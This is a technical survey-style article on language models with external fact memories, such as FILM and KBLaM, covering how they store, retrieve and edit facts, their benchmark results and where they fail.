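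The null key has to score highest whenever the store lacks the fact, and only then, which is difficult to achieve. FILM uses one learned null key for every question. *Reasoning Over Virtual Knowledge Bases With Open Predicate Relations* (Sun, Verga and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related model whose null key depends on the entity in the question. Replacing it with a single shared key reduced the share of lookups that found the right entry from 85.4% to 69.5%, and accuracy on a standard set of questions from 51.9% to 46.3%. A plausible reason is that a store may have plenty about Darwin and little about a minor colleague of his, so a score high enough to indicate a match for one may not be high enough for the other.

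### How the model learns to look things up

Wikipedia sentences aren't labeled with the facts behind them, so Verga and colleagues generated the labels automatically. They blanked out one entity in a passage and searched the store for a key whose subject appears in the passage and whose objects include the missing entity. In "Charles Darwin was born in ___ in 1809", the key (Charles Darwin, born in) qualifies. If no key qualifies, the label is null. This produced 85.6 million training examples from 30.6 million pieces of text.

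The rule is easy to apply but imperfect. If the store also lists Darwin as a citizen of the United Kingdom, that key counts as correct too, and training rewards the model for choosing a relation unrelated to the sentence. Over many examples, the model should still learn to favor the right relation, because people are not always citizens of the country where they were born.

Training then adds four penalties with equal weight. Two are for linking names in the passage to the wrong entities, one applied after the fourth layer and the other at the end. The third is for retrieving the wrong key, and the fourth is for filling the blank with the wrong entity.

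Pretraining alone does not teach FILM to answer questions well. In the 2020 tests, the model answered 15.9% of one question set correctly without further training and 56.1% after further training, called fine-tuning, on about 2,800 similar questions. Fine-tuning changes the transformer layers and the matrices that produce keys and queries, but leaves the entity and relation embeddings fixed. The program can then add a new fact about known entities without training, by looking up the subject and relation embeddings, computing a key from them and adding the object to that key's value.

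Févry and colleagues note that Entities as Experts cannot handle entities outside its fixed list, and FILM has the same limitation. A table of a million entities covers less than 1% of the items in Wikidata. Entities as Experts also did much worse when the answer was an entity it had seen fewer than 100 times in training, probably because the embeddings of these entities contained too little information. It has no entries for dates either. When asked what international day falls on 19 September (Talk Like a Pirate Day), it answered Pearl Harbor Remembrance Day. FILM could not answer a question about the year of Darwin's birth, because a year is not an entity in its table.

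### Where the memory helps and where it doesn't

Verga and colleagues compared FILM with models that rely on their weights and with models that search for passages and read them. T5-11B is a Google model with 11 billion parameters and no search. "RAG" here means the 2020 system that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name, and Fusion-in-Decoder reads 100 retrieved passages at once. WebQuestionsSP contains questions that people typed into a search engine, with answers from Freebase, a knowledge base last updated in 2016. TriviaQA contains questions from quiz websites. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

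| Model | Source of facts | WebQuestionsSP, all questions | WebQuestionsSP, answerable from the store, no overlap | TriviaQA, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILM | Fact memory | 54.7 | 72.2 | 29.1 |
| Entities as Experts | Entity embeddings | 47.4 | 42.9 | 19.0 |
| T5-11B | Weights | 49.7 | 48.5 | – |
| RAG | Passages | 50.1 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Passages | – | – | 67.6 |

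"No overlap" means that no training question has the same answer as the test question. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) found in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* that such repetition inflates scores. In WebQuestions, the larger set from which WebQuestionsSP derives, 57.9% of test answers also appear in the training data, and 27.5% of test questions are rewordings of training questions. The RAG system scored 81.0% on the reworded questions and 21.1% on questions with new answers. BART, a model without search, scored 1.6% on questions with new answers.

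FILM's lead is largest when these repeats are removed and the store contains the needed fact. It scores 72.2% on those questions, against 45.1% for RAG, and Verga and colleagues report this 27-point gap in their abstract. T5-11B is the closest rival, 24 points behind FILM. When the test also includes questions the store cannot answer, still without repeats, FILM leads the best passage-reading system by only about two points, 36.4% to 34.1%.

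The store can answer only 841 of the 1,639 test questions in WebQuestionsSP, or 51.3%. FILM got 78.1% of those right. Its overall score was 54.7%, so it got about 30% of the other questions right. The same calculation for RAG gives 62.5% on the covered questions and about 37% on the rest. FILM won overall because its lead on the covered questions was larger than its deficit on the others. One reason it did worse on the others is that about 12% of the questions in the set have no answer in Wikidata's list of entities, so FILM could not have named the answer even by guessing.

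FILM does far worse on TriviaQA, where Fusion-in-Decoder beats it by 38.5 points. Passage readers can use all of Wikipedia, which contains nearly all of the answers. Quiz questions also tend to depend on details that few knowledge bases record. For example, one question asks which early aviator flew in a plane christened Jason (Amy Johnson). Entities as Experts linked "Jason" to the hero of Greek myth and answered "Icarus". An encyclopedia article may well mention the plane's name, but a store restricted to facts about pairs of entities that often appear together on Wikipedia is unlikely to have it.

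Missing facts probably don't fully explain FILM's score of 29.1% on TriviaQA. Févry and colleagues had reported 43.2% for Entities as Experts on what appear to be the same questions, but the version that Verga and colleagues retrained for their comparison scored only 19.0%. Something in the training must have held back both FILM and the retrained model, so FILM's score is a poor measure of how well a fact memory can do on quiz questions. Its 10-point gain over the retrained model is more informative because the two had the same training settings.

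The answers in WebQuestionsSP are also unreliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked 100 of its questions by hand and judged only 52% of the answers correct. The official answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. The official answer to a question about the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, so a model with an up-to-date store would be marked wrong for giving the correct name. Errors like these affect every model in the comparison, but they make a lead of four or five points hard to interpret, though a lead of 24 points is safer.

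A second question set, FreebaseQA, is much cleaner, with nearly 99% of a sample of 60 answers correct. FILM scored 63.3% on it and the retrained Entities as Experts scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues later found that GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions correctly without access to a knowledge base. The 2021 comparisons therefore show what a fact memory added to a small model of that time, but not how much it would add to a large current model, which can recall most of these popular facts from its weights.

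### More facts in the store, fewer found

To cover more facts, Sun and colleagues took them from text instead of a knowledge base. Each entry is a pair of entities that occur together in Wikipedia, with a vector computed from the sentence around them in place of a named relation. For example, the sentence "Charles Darwin published his book *On the Origin of Species* in 1859" can become an entry for Darwin and the book even if no knowledge base has a relation for it.

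Their store of 1.6 million pairs covered 54.6% of the WebQuestionsSP questions, and when it had a relevant pair, the model found it 85.4% of the time. Each entity mentioned in a question had 8.4 pairs on average. When they added as many as 100 more for each entity, coverage rose to 82.9%, but the model had to choose among many more pairs about the same entity and found the right one only 62.2% of the time.

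Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all questions for which the model found a relevant pair. Coverage rose by 28 points, but this share rose by only 5, from 46.6% to 51.6%. Overall accuracy rose even less, from 51.9% to 53.7%, because the model had already been answering some of these questions from its weights. The store grew by only an eighth, from 1.6 million to 1.8 million pairs, so much of the difficulty seems to come from having many similar entries about one entity rather than from the store's total size.

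### Adding and replacing facts without retraining

A model that answers correctly after someone adds a fact to its memory may do so only because it had already read the fact in training. To rule this out, for each test question Verga and colleagues removed every Wikipedia passage that mentioned both the question entity and the answer entity, along with every stored fact that linked them. They trained FILM on what was left, then added the missing facts to its memory and tested it again without changing any weights.

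| | Full knowledge | Facts removed | Facts added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILM on FreebaseQA | 56.5 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| FILM on WebQuestionsSP | 40.7 | 32.3 | 39.2 |
| Entities as Experts on FreebaseQA | 45.8 | 28.6 | – |
| Entities as Experts on WebQuestionsSP | 30.9 | 29.4 | – |

Adding the facts recovered about half of the loss on FreebaseQA and about four fifths on WebQuestionsSP. So FILM can use a fact about two entities that never appeared together in its training text, although on FreebaseQA it does so less well than with a fact that also appeared in that text. Entities as Experts has no store to which such a fact could be added. Even with the facts removed, FILM scored 10 points higher than Entities as Experts on FreebaseQA, perhaps because other facts in its store still helped to narrow down the answer.

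Replacing a fact is harder than adding one, because the model may still produce the old answer from its weights. Verga and colleagues tested this by giving every question in the FreebaseQA test set a new, false answer. Each new answer shared at least three Wikipedia categories with the original and had appeared elsewhere as the object of the same relation. FILM gave the new answer 0% of the time before its memory was changed, and 54.5% of the time after the new facts replaced the old ones.

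A stricter clean-up raised this from 54.5% to 70.3%. The first method deletes only the facts that link the question's entity to the old answer, while the stricter one deletes every fact that mentions either of them. To move Darwin's birthplace to France, an editor using the stricter method would have to delete every other fact about Darwin and the United Kingdom, which is impractical for maintaining a knowledge base. Verga and colleagues present the two figures as rough bounds on what the model can do, but 54.5% is more realistic for someone correcting a single fact.

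The first version of the model scored only 30% on a similar test. Verga and colleagues explained at the time that the model could easily use added facts because they agreed with its training text, whereas replaced facts contradicted it. The formula for $y$ shows how such a conflict can arise. If the null key keeps some weight, the old answer enters $y$ through $c$, and the lookup can select a leftover fact about the same person. Newer models face the same kind of knowledge conflict, and their weights hold far more information that a replaced fact could contradict.

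### From one blank to running text

FILM always answers with a single entity from its table, so it cannot explain the answer, give a number, or write a paragraph in which some words depend on stored facts and most do not. A model that writes text has to determine at every word whether to use the memory.

An earlier model, described in *A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2016), did make that decision. It combined a list of facts with a recurrent network, the main design for language models before transformers, and wrote short biographies of film actors. Before each word, it computed a key and picked the best-matching fact about the actor. For words such as "was" and "in", it could instead pick a special entry called "Not-a-Fact", which plays a similar role to FILM's null. It then either took a word from its general vocabulary or copied one from the fact. In "Rogers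 was born in Latrobe, Pennsylvania in 1928", "Rogers", "Latrobe, Pennsylvania" and "1928" come from facts, and the other words come from the vocabulary.

Copying let the model write names it had never seen in training. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The fact memory lowered perplexity from 39.4 to 28.0, but only to 38.3 with copying switched off, so nearly all of the gain came from copying. When Ahn and colleagues changed the birthplace of the actress Louise Allbritton from Oklahoma to Chicago in the memory, the model wrote "Chicago" and left the other words unchanged.

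For the same biography, the memory did not contain Allbritton's place of death, which was Mexico. The model retrieved her place of birth instead and wrote that she had died in Oklahoma. A fact memory can therefore also cause a factual error when the nearest entry is about the right person but the wrong relation.

The 2019 paper *Barack's Wife Hillary* takes its title from a mistake language models made because the two names so often occur together. It introduced a model that selects facts from a knowledge base according to the text so far and copies from them. The model's search was easy because the researchers specified whom the text was about and loaded only that person's facts, 79 on average.

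Liu, Yogatama and Blunsom (2022), in *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models*, gave a transformer a fact memory that changes as the text goes on. After each stretch of several hundred tokens, their program picks the five most distinctive entities in it and fetches facts about them, keeping between 300 and 800 triples at a time. When the memory is full, new triples push out the oldest. A small network turns each triple into a vector $r_p$, which serves as both key and value, and the model attends to these vectors before it predicts each token. If $h_t$ is the transformer's own vector at token $t$, and $m_t$ is the blend of triples that attention returns, the model combines them with a gate:

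$$g_t = \sigma(W_g[h_t ; m_t]), \qquad z_t = g_t \odot h_t + (1-g_t) \odot m_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The gate plays the same role as FILM's $\lambda$, but it has a separate value for each number in the vector and is recomputed for every token. On average, it gave the transformer's own vector a weight of 0.87 when the model was predicting a name and 0.92 for other words, so the memory had somewhat more influence on names.

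The gains were small. Perplexity fell from 19.9 to 19.2 on Wikipedia articles and from 21.5 to 20.7 on news, mostly from better predictions of names. Adding more than 300 triples brought no further benefit on Wikipedia articles. The source of the facts mattered more. Triples that a program had extracted from the training articles improved predictions, but triples from Freebase did not. Liu and colleagues think that Freebase's facts, such as a person's occupation or religion, are too general for most sentences. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a model more accurate by giving it a checked knowledge base, because no editor had checked the facts that helped.

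Five people also compared continuations of 1,000 passages with and without the memory, and judged the version with the memory more coherent in 612 cases and more knowledgeable in 584. Neither judgement shows whether the statements were true.

Editing the memory did change the generated text. With the triple (Obama, born in, Hawaii) in the memory, the model continued "Obama was born in" with "Hawaii". When the researchers changed the triple to Kenya and then to Paris, the model's continuation changed to match each time. In this single hand-picked example, the method worked equally well for true and false facts.

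Liu and colleagues' model writes free text but holds only a few hundred facts at a time, while FILM searches 1.7 million keys to fill in one blank. Both teams trained the model and its memory together. This is practical for a model with a hundred million weights, but much less so for today's large models, because few developers can afford to train one from scratch.

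## How can a fact memory be added to an already trained model?

KBLaM (Knowledge Base augmented Language Model) adds a fact memory to an already trained model. Wang and colleagues developed it at Microsoft and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used Meta's Llama 3 8B and left all its original weights unchanged. Training adjusts only added matrices, which turn facts into keys and values that Llama's attention layers can use. Unlike FILM, the resulting model writes ordinary text.

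### From a triple to a key and a value

KBLaM stores each fact as a name, a property and a value, such as (Charles Darwin, birthplace, United Kingdom). A sentence encoder, which turns any piece of text into a single embedding, produces the key from "The birthplace of Charles Darwin" and the value from "United Kingdom". Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's ada-002, whose embeddings have 1,536 numbers whether the text is one word or a paragraph.

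Llama cannot use these embeddings directly, because its own keys and values have a different form, which also varies from layer to layer. KBLaM therefore has two learned matrices for each of Llama's 32 layers. If $f$ is the encoder, the key and value of fact $m$ at one layer are

$$\tilde{k}_m = \tilde{W}_K\, f(\text{the property of the name}), \qquad \tilde{v}_m = \tilde{W}_V\, f(\text{the value})$$

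The fact has 32 keys and 32 values, as many as a single token has in the key-value cache. Writing this short fact as a sentence in the prompt would take roughly ten tokens, and a fact with a longer value would take more.

FILM builds its keys from learned embeddings of known entities and relations, and its values are entities from a fixed table. KBLaM uses a sentence encoder, which accepts any text, so it can store a fact about a newly founded company, and the value can be a date or a whole sentence.

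### How the prompt reads the facts

At each layer, the model computes two queries for every token in the prompt, the usual query $q$ for the other tokens and a second query $\tilde{q}$ for the facts. The matrices that produce the second query start as copies of Llama's own query matrices and then change during training. They add about 540 million weights to the model, while its original weights stay frozen.

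For the $n$th token, let $s_m = \tilde{q}_n \cdot \tilde{k}_m / \sqrt{d}$ be the score of fact $m$, and $t_i = q_n \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$ the score of token $i$. With $M$ facts in the store, the output of the layer is

$$\tilde{y}_n = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{s_m}\, \tilde{v}_m + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t_i}\, v_i}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{s_m} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t_i}}$$

This is ordinary attention with extra entries. Suppose the store holds three facts with scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the prompt has five tokens, each with a score of 2. The best-matching fact gets 57% of the attention weight, the other two facts share 4%, and the prompt gets 39%. If the store is empty, the first sum in each line disappears and Llama behaves exactly as it did before.

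Facts have keys and values but no queries, so they never attend to each other or to the prompt. A prompt of $N$ tokens with $M$ facts needs about $N(M+N)$ comparisons per layer, so doubling the number of facts roughly doubles the work. For a question of 20 tokens and 10,000 facts, that is about 200,000 comparisons. If each fact were written as a 27-token sentence, like Zahn and Chana's, the 10,000 facts would fill 270,000 tokens and need about 36 billion comparisons. If the provider had already cached that text, the 20 new tokens would need only 5.4 million, so a fairer estimate is that the fact memory needs 27 times fewer comparisons. The rest of each layer handles only the prompt's tokens, so its computation does not depend on the number of facts.

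With KBLaM, Wang and colleagues fitted more than 10,000 facts on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but they could test only 200 facts as text in the prompt. This comparison overstates KBLaM's advantage. The keys and values of 200 facts in a prompt should take up about 0.7 gigabytes, so the limit probably came from attention code that stored every score. RAG is a better comparison. KBLaM with 512 facts in its store used about as much memory as RAG with five retrieved facts in the prompt, and KBLaM generated each token faster.

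KBLaM's memory use grows only linearly with the number of facts, but it can still become large. *AtlasKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later design based on KBLaM, found that KBLaM needed over 40 gigabytes for 100,000 facts.

Because each fact's vectors depend only on its own text, an editor can change one fact without changing the others. To correct Darwin's birthplace, the program encodes the new value, multiplies it by the 32 value matrices and overwrites the old vectors, without the recomputing that a cached prompt would need. The order of the facts doesn't matter, so KBLaM cannot have the trouble that some models have with facts in the middle of a long prompt.

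The same independence means the store never combines two facts. To name the capital of the country where Darwin was born, the model has to read the country from one entry at one layer, then use it to look up the capital in another entry at a later layer. Wang and colleagues trained the model on questions about two separate entities but left questions that chain facts together for future work.

### Keeping the facts from outweighing the question

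Facts and prompt tokens share one softmax, so a large store can take nearly all the attention. Huang and colleagues rewrite KBLaM's formula in a way that makes this easier to see. Let $c$ be the output that ordinary attention over the prompt would give, and $f$ the output of attention over the facts alone. Then

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda c + (1 - \lambda) f, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_i e^{t_i}}{\sum_m e^{s_m} + \sum_i e^{t_i}}$$

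This is the same mixture that FILM uses, but KBLaM has no null key to set $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ depends on how the prompt's scores compare with the combined scores of all the facts, including the irrelevant ones.

Suppose every score is the same and the prompt has 20 tokens. With 100 facts, the facts get $100/120$, or 83%, of the attention. With 10,000 facts they get 99.8%, and the model has almost no information left about what the user asked. Wang and colleagues solve this by changing each fact's score once training is over:

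$$s_m' = s_m + \ln C - \ln M$$

This multiplies every fact's weight by $C/M$. Here $C$ is 100, the largest number of facts the model saw at once in training. With 10,000 facts, the change divides each weight by 100, and the facts' total share returns to 83%.

The correction preserves attention to the question, but it does not help the right fact stand out from the others. Suppose the right fact scores 6 and everything else scores 0. With the correction, the right fact gets 77% of the attention in a store of 100 facts, 25% in a store of 1,000 and 3% in a store of 10,000. Without the correction, the last figure would be slightly higher, at about 4%. The correction reduces every fact's weight by the same factor, and the wrong facts still outnumber the right one.

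The balance also depends on the prompt's length. With equal scores and a 2,000-token prompt, the facts together would get less than 5% of the attention. Wang and colleagues tested short questions, so it is unclear how well the correction works in a long conversation. Some later designs give facts and text separate attention instead.

### Training on invented facts

Training has to teach the new matrices to produce vectors that Llama can use. Each example consists of a question $Q$, its answer $A$ and a small store of facts, and the training program solves

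$$\max_{\theta}\ \log p_{\theta,\phi}(A \mid Q, \text{facts})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the new matrices and $\phi$ for Llama's fixed weights. When the right answer gets a low probability, the program traces the error back through Llama's layers but adjusts only $\theta$. Nothing in this objective tells the model which fact to attend to. It learns to find the right one because that makes the answer more probable, and Wang and colleagues could see the result most clearly in the 15th layer, where the relevant fact usually drew the most attention.

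Wang and colleagues had GPT, OpenAI's language model, invent 45,000 names and give each a description, an objective and a purpose, which made about 135,000 facts. They told it to make the facts unrelated to the names, so "Posh Poodle" is a line of organic teas and "Maserati Vasco da Gama" is a smart lighting system. A model that guessed from the name would get these wrong, so training rewards it for reading the store.

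For each example, the program drew a store of 10 to 100 facts from the first 120,000. A question might need one of them, several or none, and the rest served as distractors. Some questions also asked for an opinion about the fact. When the store lacked the answer, the correct response was an apology that the information was missing, which taught the model to decline. Training did not converge with larger stores. The full run covered 8 million questions, counting repeats, and took one or two days on a single GPU.

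Wang and colleagues also tried attaching the facts to fewer layers. With facts at every third layer, the wording of answers stayed about as good, but the model more often declined questions it could have answered. With facts at every tenth layer, it never declined a question. In the early layers, the vectors of different facts are nearly alike, so they may serve more to make the model use the store than to supply information.

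### Why the matrices work for new facts

Training should teach the matrices to translate the encoder's embeddings into Llama's keys and values in a way that does not depend on the invented facts used for training. If training had stored those facts in the matrices instead, the method would be useless for anyone else's facts.

A linear map is well suited to this. Each embedding has 1,536 numbers, so it can be written as a weighted sum of 1,536 independent embeddings. The matrix's output for those determines its output for every other embedding. The 120,000 facts far outnumber the 1,536 directions the matrix has to learn, so it has little room to memorise each fact separately.

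This argument works only if the training facts vary in all the directions that matter. Every key in KBLaM's training data names one of three properties: description, objectives or purpose, so training barely covers properties such as "the birthplace of" or "the boiling point of". Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of attention on facts with thousands of different properties. With 100 facts from real emails in the store, the right fact got the most attention 76% of the time, against 51% for a KBLaM model trained on the original data with the same small encoder. On facts from a large web-based collection, the figures were 96% and 24%. The email result is the fairer comparison because Huang and colleagues built the web facts in the same way as their own training data.

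Those emails came from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Wang and colleagues had first used them to test whether KBLaM worked on facts that GPT had not invented. They trained a small language model to extract descriptions, objectives and purposes from the emails, and removed duplicates. KBLaM answered worse than it did on invented facts, but better than Llama did without any facts. The property names were the same as in training, so the drop must have come from the names and values. Enron's include "A solicitors' partnership" and details of electricity contracts, which are very different from invented examples such as a line of organic teas.

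### What a single vector loses

The sample answers show that the drop in quality includes factual errors. In one Enron fact, the objective of Unocal, an oil company, is to "secure OPIC funds for offshore oil and natural gas projects". OPIC was a US government agency that financed American investment abroad. KBLaM answered that Unocal's objectives include securing offshore oil and gas reserves, which is on topic but false. When the fact was in the prompt, Llama repeated it word for word.

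KBLaM also changed invented facts, though less seriously. It turned "clean and sustainable energy" into "clean and renewable energy", and it described a product meant to provide real-time alerts and support remote monitoring as one that provides real-time monitoring and sends alerts.

KBLaM stores each value in one vector of fixed length, which Wang and colleagues consider acceptable for descriptions but a problem for exact names and numbers. In a prompt, a seven-digit number takes up several tokens, each with its own key and value, and the model can copy them one after another. With KBLaM, the model must work out every digit in turn from a single vector. Wang and colleagues suggest using more vectors for longer values.

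Developers train sentence encoders to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so two sentences that differ only in a number get very similar embeddings. An embedding may therefore fail to record a telephone number accurately, although its 1,536 numbers are in principle more than enough to do so. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 encoders with questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. The embedding of the question should be closer to that of an answer with a 20% stake than to that of an answer with a 5% stake. On average the encoders got this right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers they did no better than guessing.

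This evidence about KBLaM is indirect, because Ada-002 was not among the 13 encoders and an embedding might contain a number in a form that a simple measure of closeness misses but a learned matrix could recover. Yu, Huang and Liu (2025) provide more direct evidence in *SR-KI*. They gave each fact a random letter as a label and asked the model for both the answer and the label. With 100 facts, KBLaM gave the right label 97% of the time, but the wording of its answers matched the stored values less closely than when the facts were in the prompt (0.87 against 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). The labels were also stored as values, so a single letter seems to survive the compression better than a name.

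FILM avoids this loss because its values are entities with exact names, whereas KBLaM accepts any text as a value but may return a paraphrase.

Errors with numbers can also arise earlier, when facts are extracted from documents. In *From Documents to KBLaM*, Zyurikov and Khodorchenko extracted facts from real documents and trained KBLaM on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini. A language model scored the correctness of 50 answers per set on a scale from 0 to 1. On financial regulations, the score rose from 0.42 without KBLaM to 0.62 with it. On passages full of numbers, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.19. They attribute this smaller gain mainly to the extraction, since the extracted facts scored 0.92 for correctness on the regulations and 0.38 on the number-heavy passages.

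Even these modest gains may overstate what the stored facts contributed. The extraction program was given each question and its reference answer, which it would not have in normal use. On a third set, of general reading questions, removing the content of every fact only lowered the overlap between KBLaM's answers and the reference answers from 0.55 to 0.51. Much of the model's performance there must have come from something other than the facts, such as training on that style of question.

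### Letting the model compute its own keys and values

If a sentence encoder blurs the wording, one alternative is to have the frozen model read each fact and save the keys and values it computes. *Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training.

One method builds the memory from a collection of documents. The model extracts triples from each sentence, and a program records which sentence each triple came from. The program then writes each triple as a short statement, such as "SFTSV infection causes fever" (SFTSV is a virus spread by ticks), runs it through the model, and saves the keys and values from every layer. It does the same with a sentence that introduces each entity. Because the model produced these keys and values, they are in the form its attention layers already use. The memory stores a separate key and value for each token, which preserves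 the exact wording, but a fact takes up as much space as it would in a cached prompt.

Knowledge Capsules first searches for a few relevant facts, whereas KBLaM gives the model every fact at once. The program identifies the entity a question is about and follows links from that entity to related facts. It ranks these facts by how well their source sentences match the question, then loads the saved vectors of the best ones into the model's cache. It also adds the source sentences to the prompt. After the model answers, a filter deletes sentences from the answer that share few words with the evidence.

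Ju and colleagues tested the method with two frozen models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, HotpotQA contains questions that require several passages to answer, and MedHopQA contains questions about which drugs interact, where each answer is a database code. Scores are percentages of exactly correct answers. "Text only" uses the same kind of linked search as the full method but adds no vectors.

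| Test (number of questions) | Model | No search | Vectors only | Text only | Text and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (100) | Qwen2.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| Natural Questions (100) | Mistral | 34.0 | 17.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| HotpotQA (120) | Qwen2.5 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| HotpotQA (120) | Mistral | 30.8 | 16.7 | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| MedHopQA, short form (40) | Qwen2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
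| MedHopQA, short form (40) | Mistral | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| MedHopQA (342) | Qwen2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| MedHopQA (342) | Mistral | 0.0 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 33.3 |

Adding vectors to the text never lowered the score, but most of the gains are small. Qwen2.5 gained one question out of 120 on HotpotQA and four out of 40 (10 points) on the short form of MedHopQA. Only Mistral's increase from 13.5% to 33.3% is clearly larger than chance would explain, and Qwen2.5 gained just one point on the same questions. Most of the improvement over having no search comes from finding the right text and putting it in the prompt.

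With vectors only, the models usually did worse than with no search at all. This casts doubt on the approach but doesn't test the capsules directly, because the vectors came from whole sentences that an ordinary search had found. The results therefore don't show how well a model would do with the capsules' vectors and no text, and neither does the study's breakdown of what each part contributes. According to the description, the breakdown's row for the method without linked search should match the "vectors only" scores, but it repeats the scores of plain RAG.

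### Why a frozen model ignores unfamiliar vectors

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) describes an attempt to give a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, a memory for facts that users mention. Along with the method that worked, it lists four that failed. All four were attempts to change the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next.

Wind first averaged the embeddings of a fact's words and added the result to the hidden states, but the model's output did not change. Wind also trained a small network to convert the facts into a more suitable form. The training converged, but the network had no effect on what the model wrote. Replacing the hidden states near the end of the model with a fact's embedding had too much effect, and the model kept repeating one word ("Mark Mark Mark"). Finally, Wind trained the whole injection process on the model's answers, and the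 model got every training fact right but every new fact wrong.

Wind's explanation is that a frozen model has only learned to process hidden states of the kind it produces itself. An outside vector can differ from these simply in length. In Qwen3-4B, for example, hidden states have a length of about 700, while the rows of the output matrix have a length of about 1. Adding one of these rows to a hidden state changes the hidden state's direction by less than a tenth of a degree. Even a vector of the right length can point in a direction that later layers do nothing useful with.

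The method that worked uses vectors the model already has. To choose the next token, a model compares its last hidden state with a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "chef" is therefore the direction that makes "chef" more probable. Wind adds one key and one value to the attention at layer 35 of 36, and computes the value from that row:

$$v = \alpha\, \frac{w_{\text{chef}}}{\lVert w_{\text{chef}} \rVert}\, \lVert h \rVert$$

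Here $w_{\text{chef}}$ is the row, $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The program adds the pair only for the first token of the answer, because otherwise the repetition returns. With these values, the model answered correctly for 7 of 8 facts not used in training, compared with none of the 8 when the values came from a trained network.

Eight facts are very few, and the method can supply only one token, so it cannot supply "New York". Wind also concludes that learned value encoders do not generalise, which is too broad, because KBLaM's value matrices are learned and work for new facts. The amount of training probably explains the difference. Wind's network was trained on 68 examples, few enough to memorise, while KBLaM's matrices were trained on 120,000 facts. KBLaM also supplies facts at every layer, so the model can use them at many points.

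How the memory connects to the model also matters. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) compared six ways of attaching a trained memory of past conversations to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At the smaller memory size, three scored between 7% and 18% on a test of remembering, and the other three scored below 0.4%. One of the low-scoring methods added keys and values to the model's own attention, broadly as KBLaM does. The memory held conversations rather than triples, and GPT-2 is a weak model, but the result suggests that adding keys and values does not guarantee a working memory.

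Another difficulty is that a frozen model's hidden states can be too similar to work well as keys. Wind found that the hidden states for "wife" and "brother" had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The model can tell the words apart, but most of each vector records that the word is a kind of relationship. A small network trained to bring out the differences cut the average similarity of such pairs from 0.98 to 0.09, and accuracy at identifying the relation in a question rose from 50% to 99.7%. Identifying the relation in what users say was much harder. The system was right in only 47% of 132 test cases, many of them deliberately messy, and a fact stored under the wrong relation is hard to find again.

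## How does the model find the right fact among thousands or millions?

When a model reads from a fact memory, it divides its attention among all the stored facts, so the right fact tends to get a smaller share as the store grows. If the right fact scores 6 and all the others score 0, it gets 80% of the attention that goes to the store when there are 100 facts, but only 4% when there are 10,000.

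To receive a share $p$ of that attention in a store of $M$ facts, the right fact has to outscore the others by

$$\Delta = \ln(M-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

To get an 80% share, the right fact must outscore the others by 6.0 in a store of 100 facts, 10.6 with 10,000, 15.2 with a million and 22.1 with a billion. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts adds only 2.3 to this margin. But the model has to learn the margin in training, and training on stores of 100 facts gives less and less reward for increasing it beyond 6.

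A model can avoid the dilution by keeping only the few highest-scoring facts, as FILM does. The right fact then has to rank near the top, which also gets harder as the store grows, because a larger store is more likely to contain a wrong fact with a high score. If the wrong facts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a right fact that scores 4 above their average ranks first 99.7% of the time among 100 facts, about 73% of the time among 10,000, and almost never among a million. Finding the right fact in a real store is harder still, because some of the wrong facts are about the same person as the right one.

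### How KBLaM's retrieval declines

Yu and colleagues, who built the SR-KI fact memory at Baidu, measured this decline in KBLaM. They retrained it on Chinese facts from Wikidata and checked how often the needed entries were among the ten that received the most attention (recall at 10). This was 47% with 100 entries in the store, 9.5% with 1,000 and 1.2% with 10,000. Picking ten entries at random would give 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so KBLaM still beat chance but was far too inaccurate to be useful. Half of the entries were letter labels for the facts, so 10,000 entries held only about 5,000 facts.

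These figures come from a single layer, the 25th, and understate what KBLaM could do with a smaller store. With 1,000 entries, it gave the right label 78% of the time even though few of the needed entries ranked in the top ten at that layer, so lower-ranked entries or other layers must have supplied the information. But KBLaM did fail with 10,000 entries, giving the right label less than 1% of the time.

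Wang and colleagues, who designed KBLaM, reported that it scales to 10,000 facts "with little performance degradation". They ranked facts by the model's attention at its 15th layer and found that the right fact usually came first, even in large stores. But they took most of their test facts from the same invented collection as the training facts. That collection has only three kinds of relation, compared with 139 in the Wikidata test set, so a model that had matched the name only had to choose among three relations.

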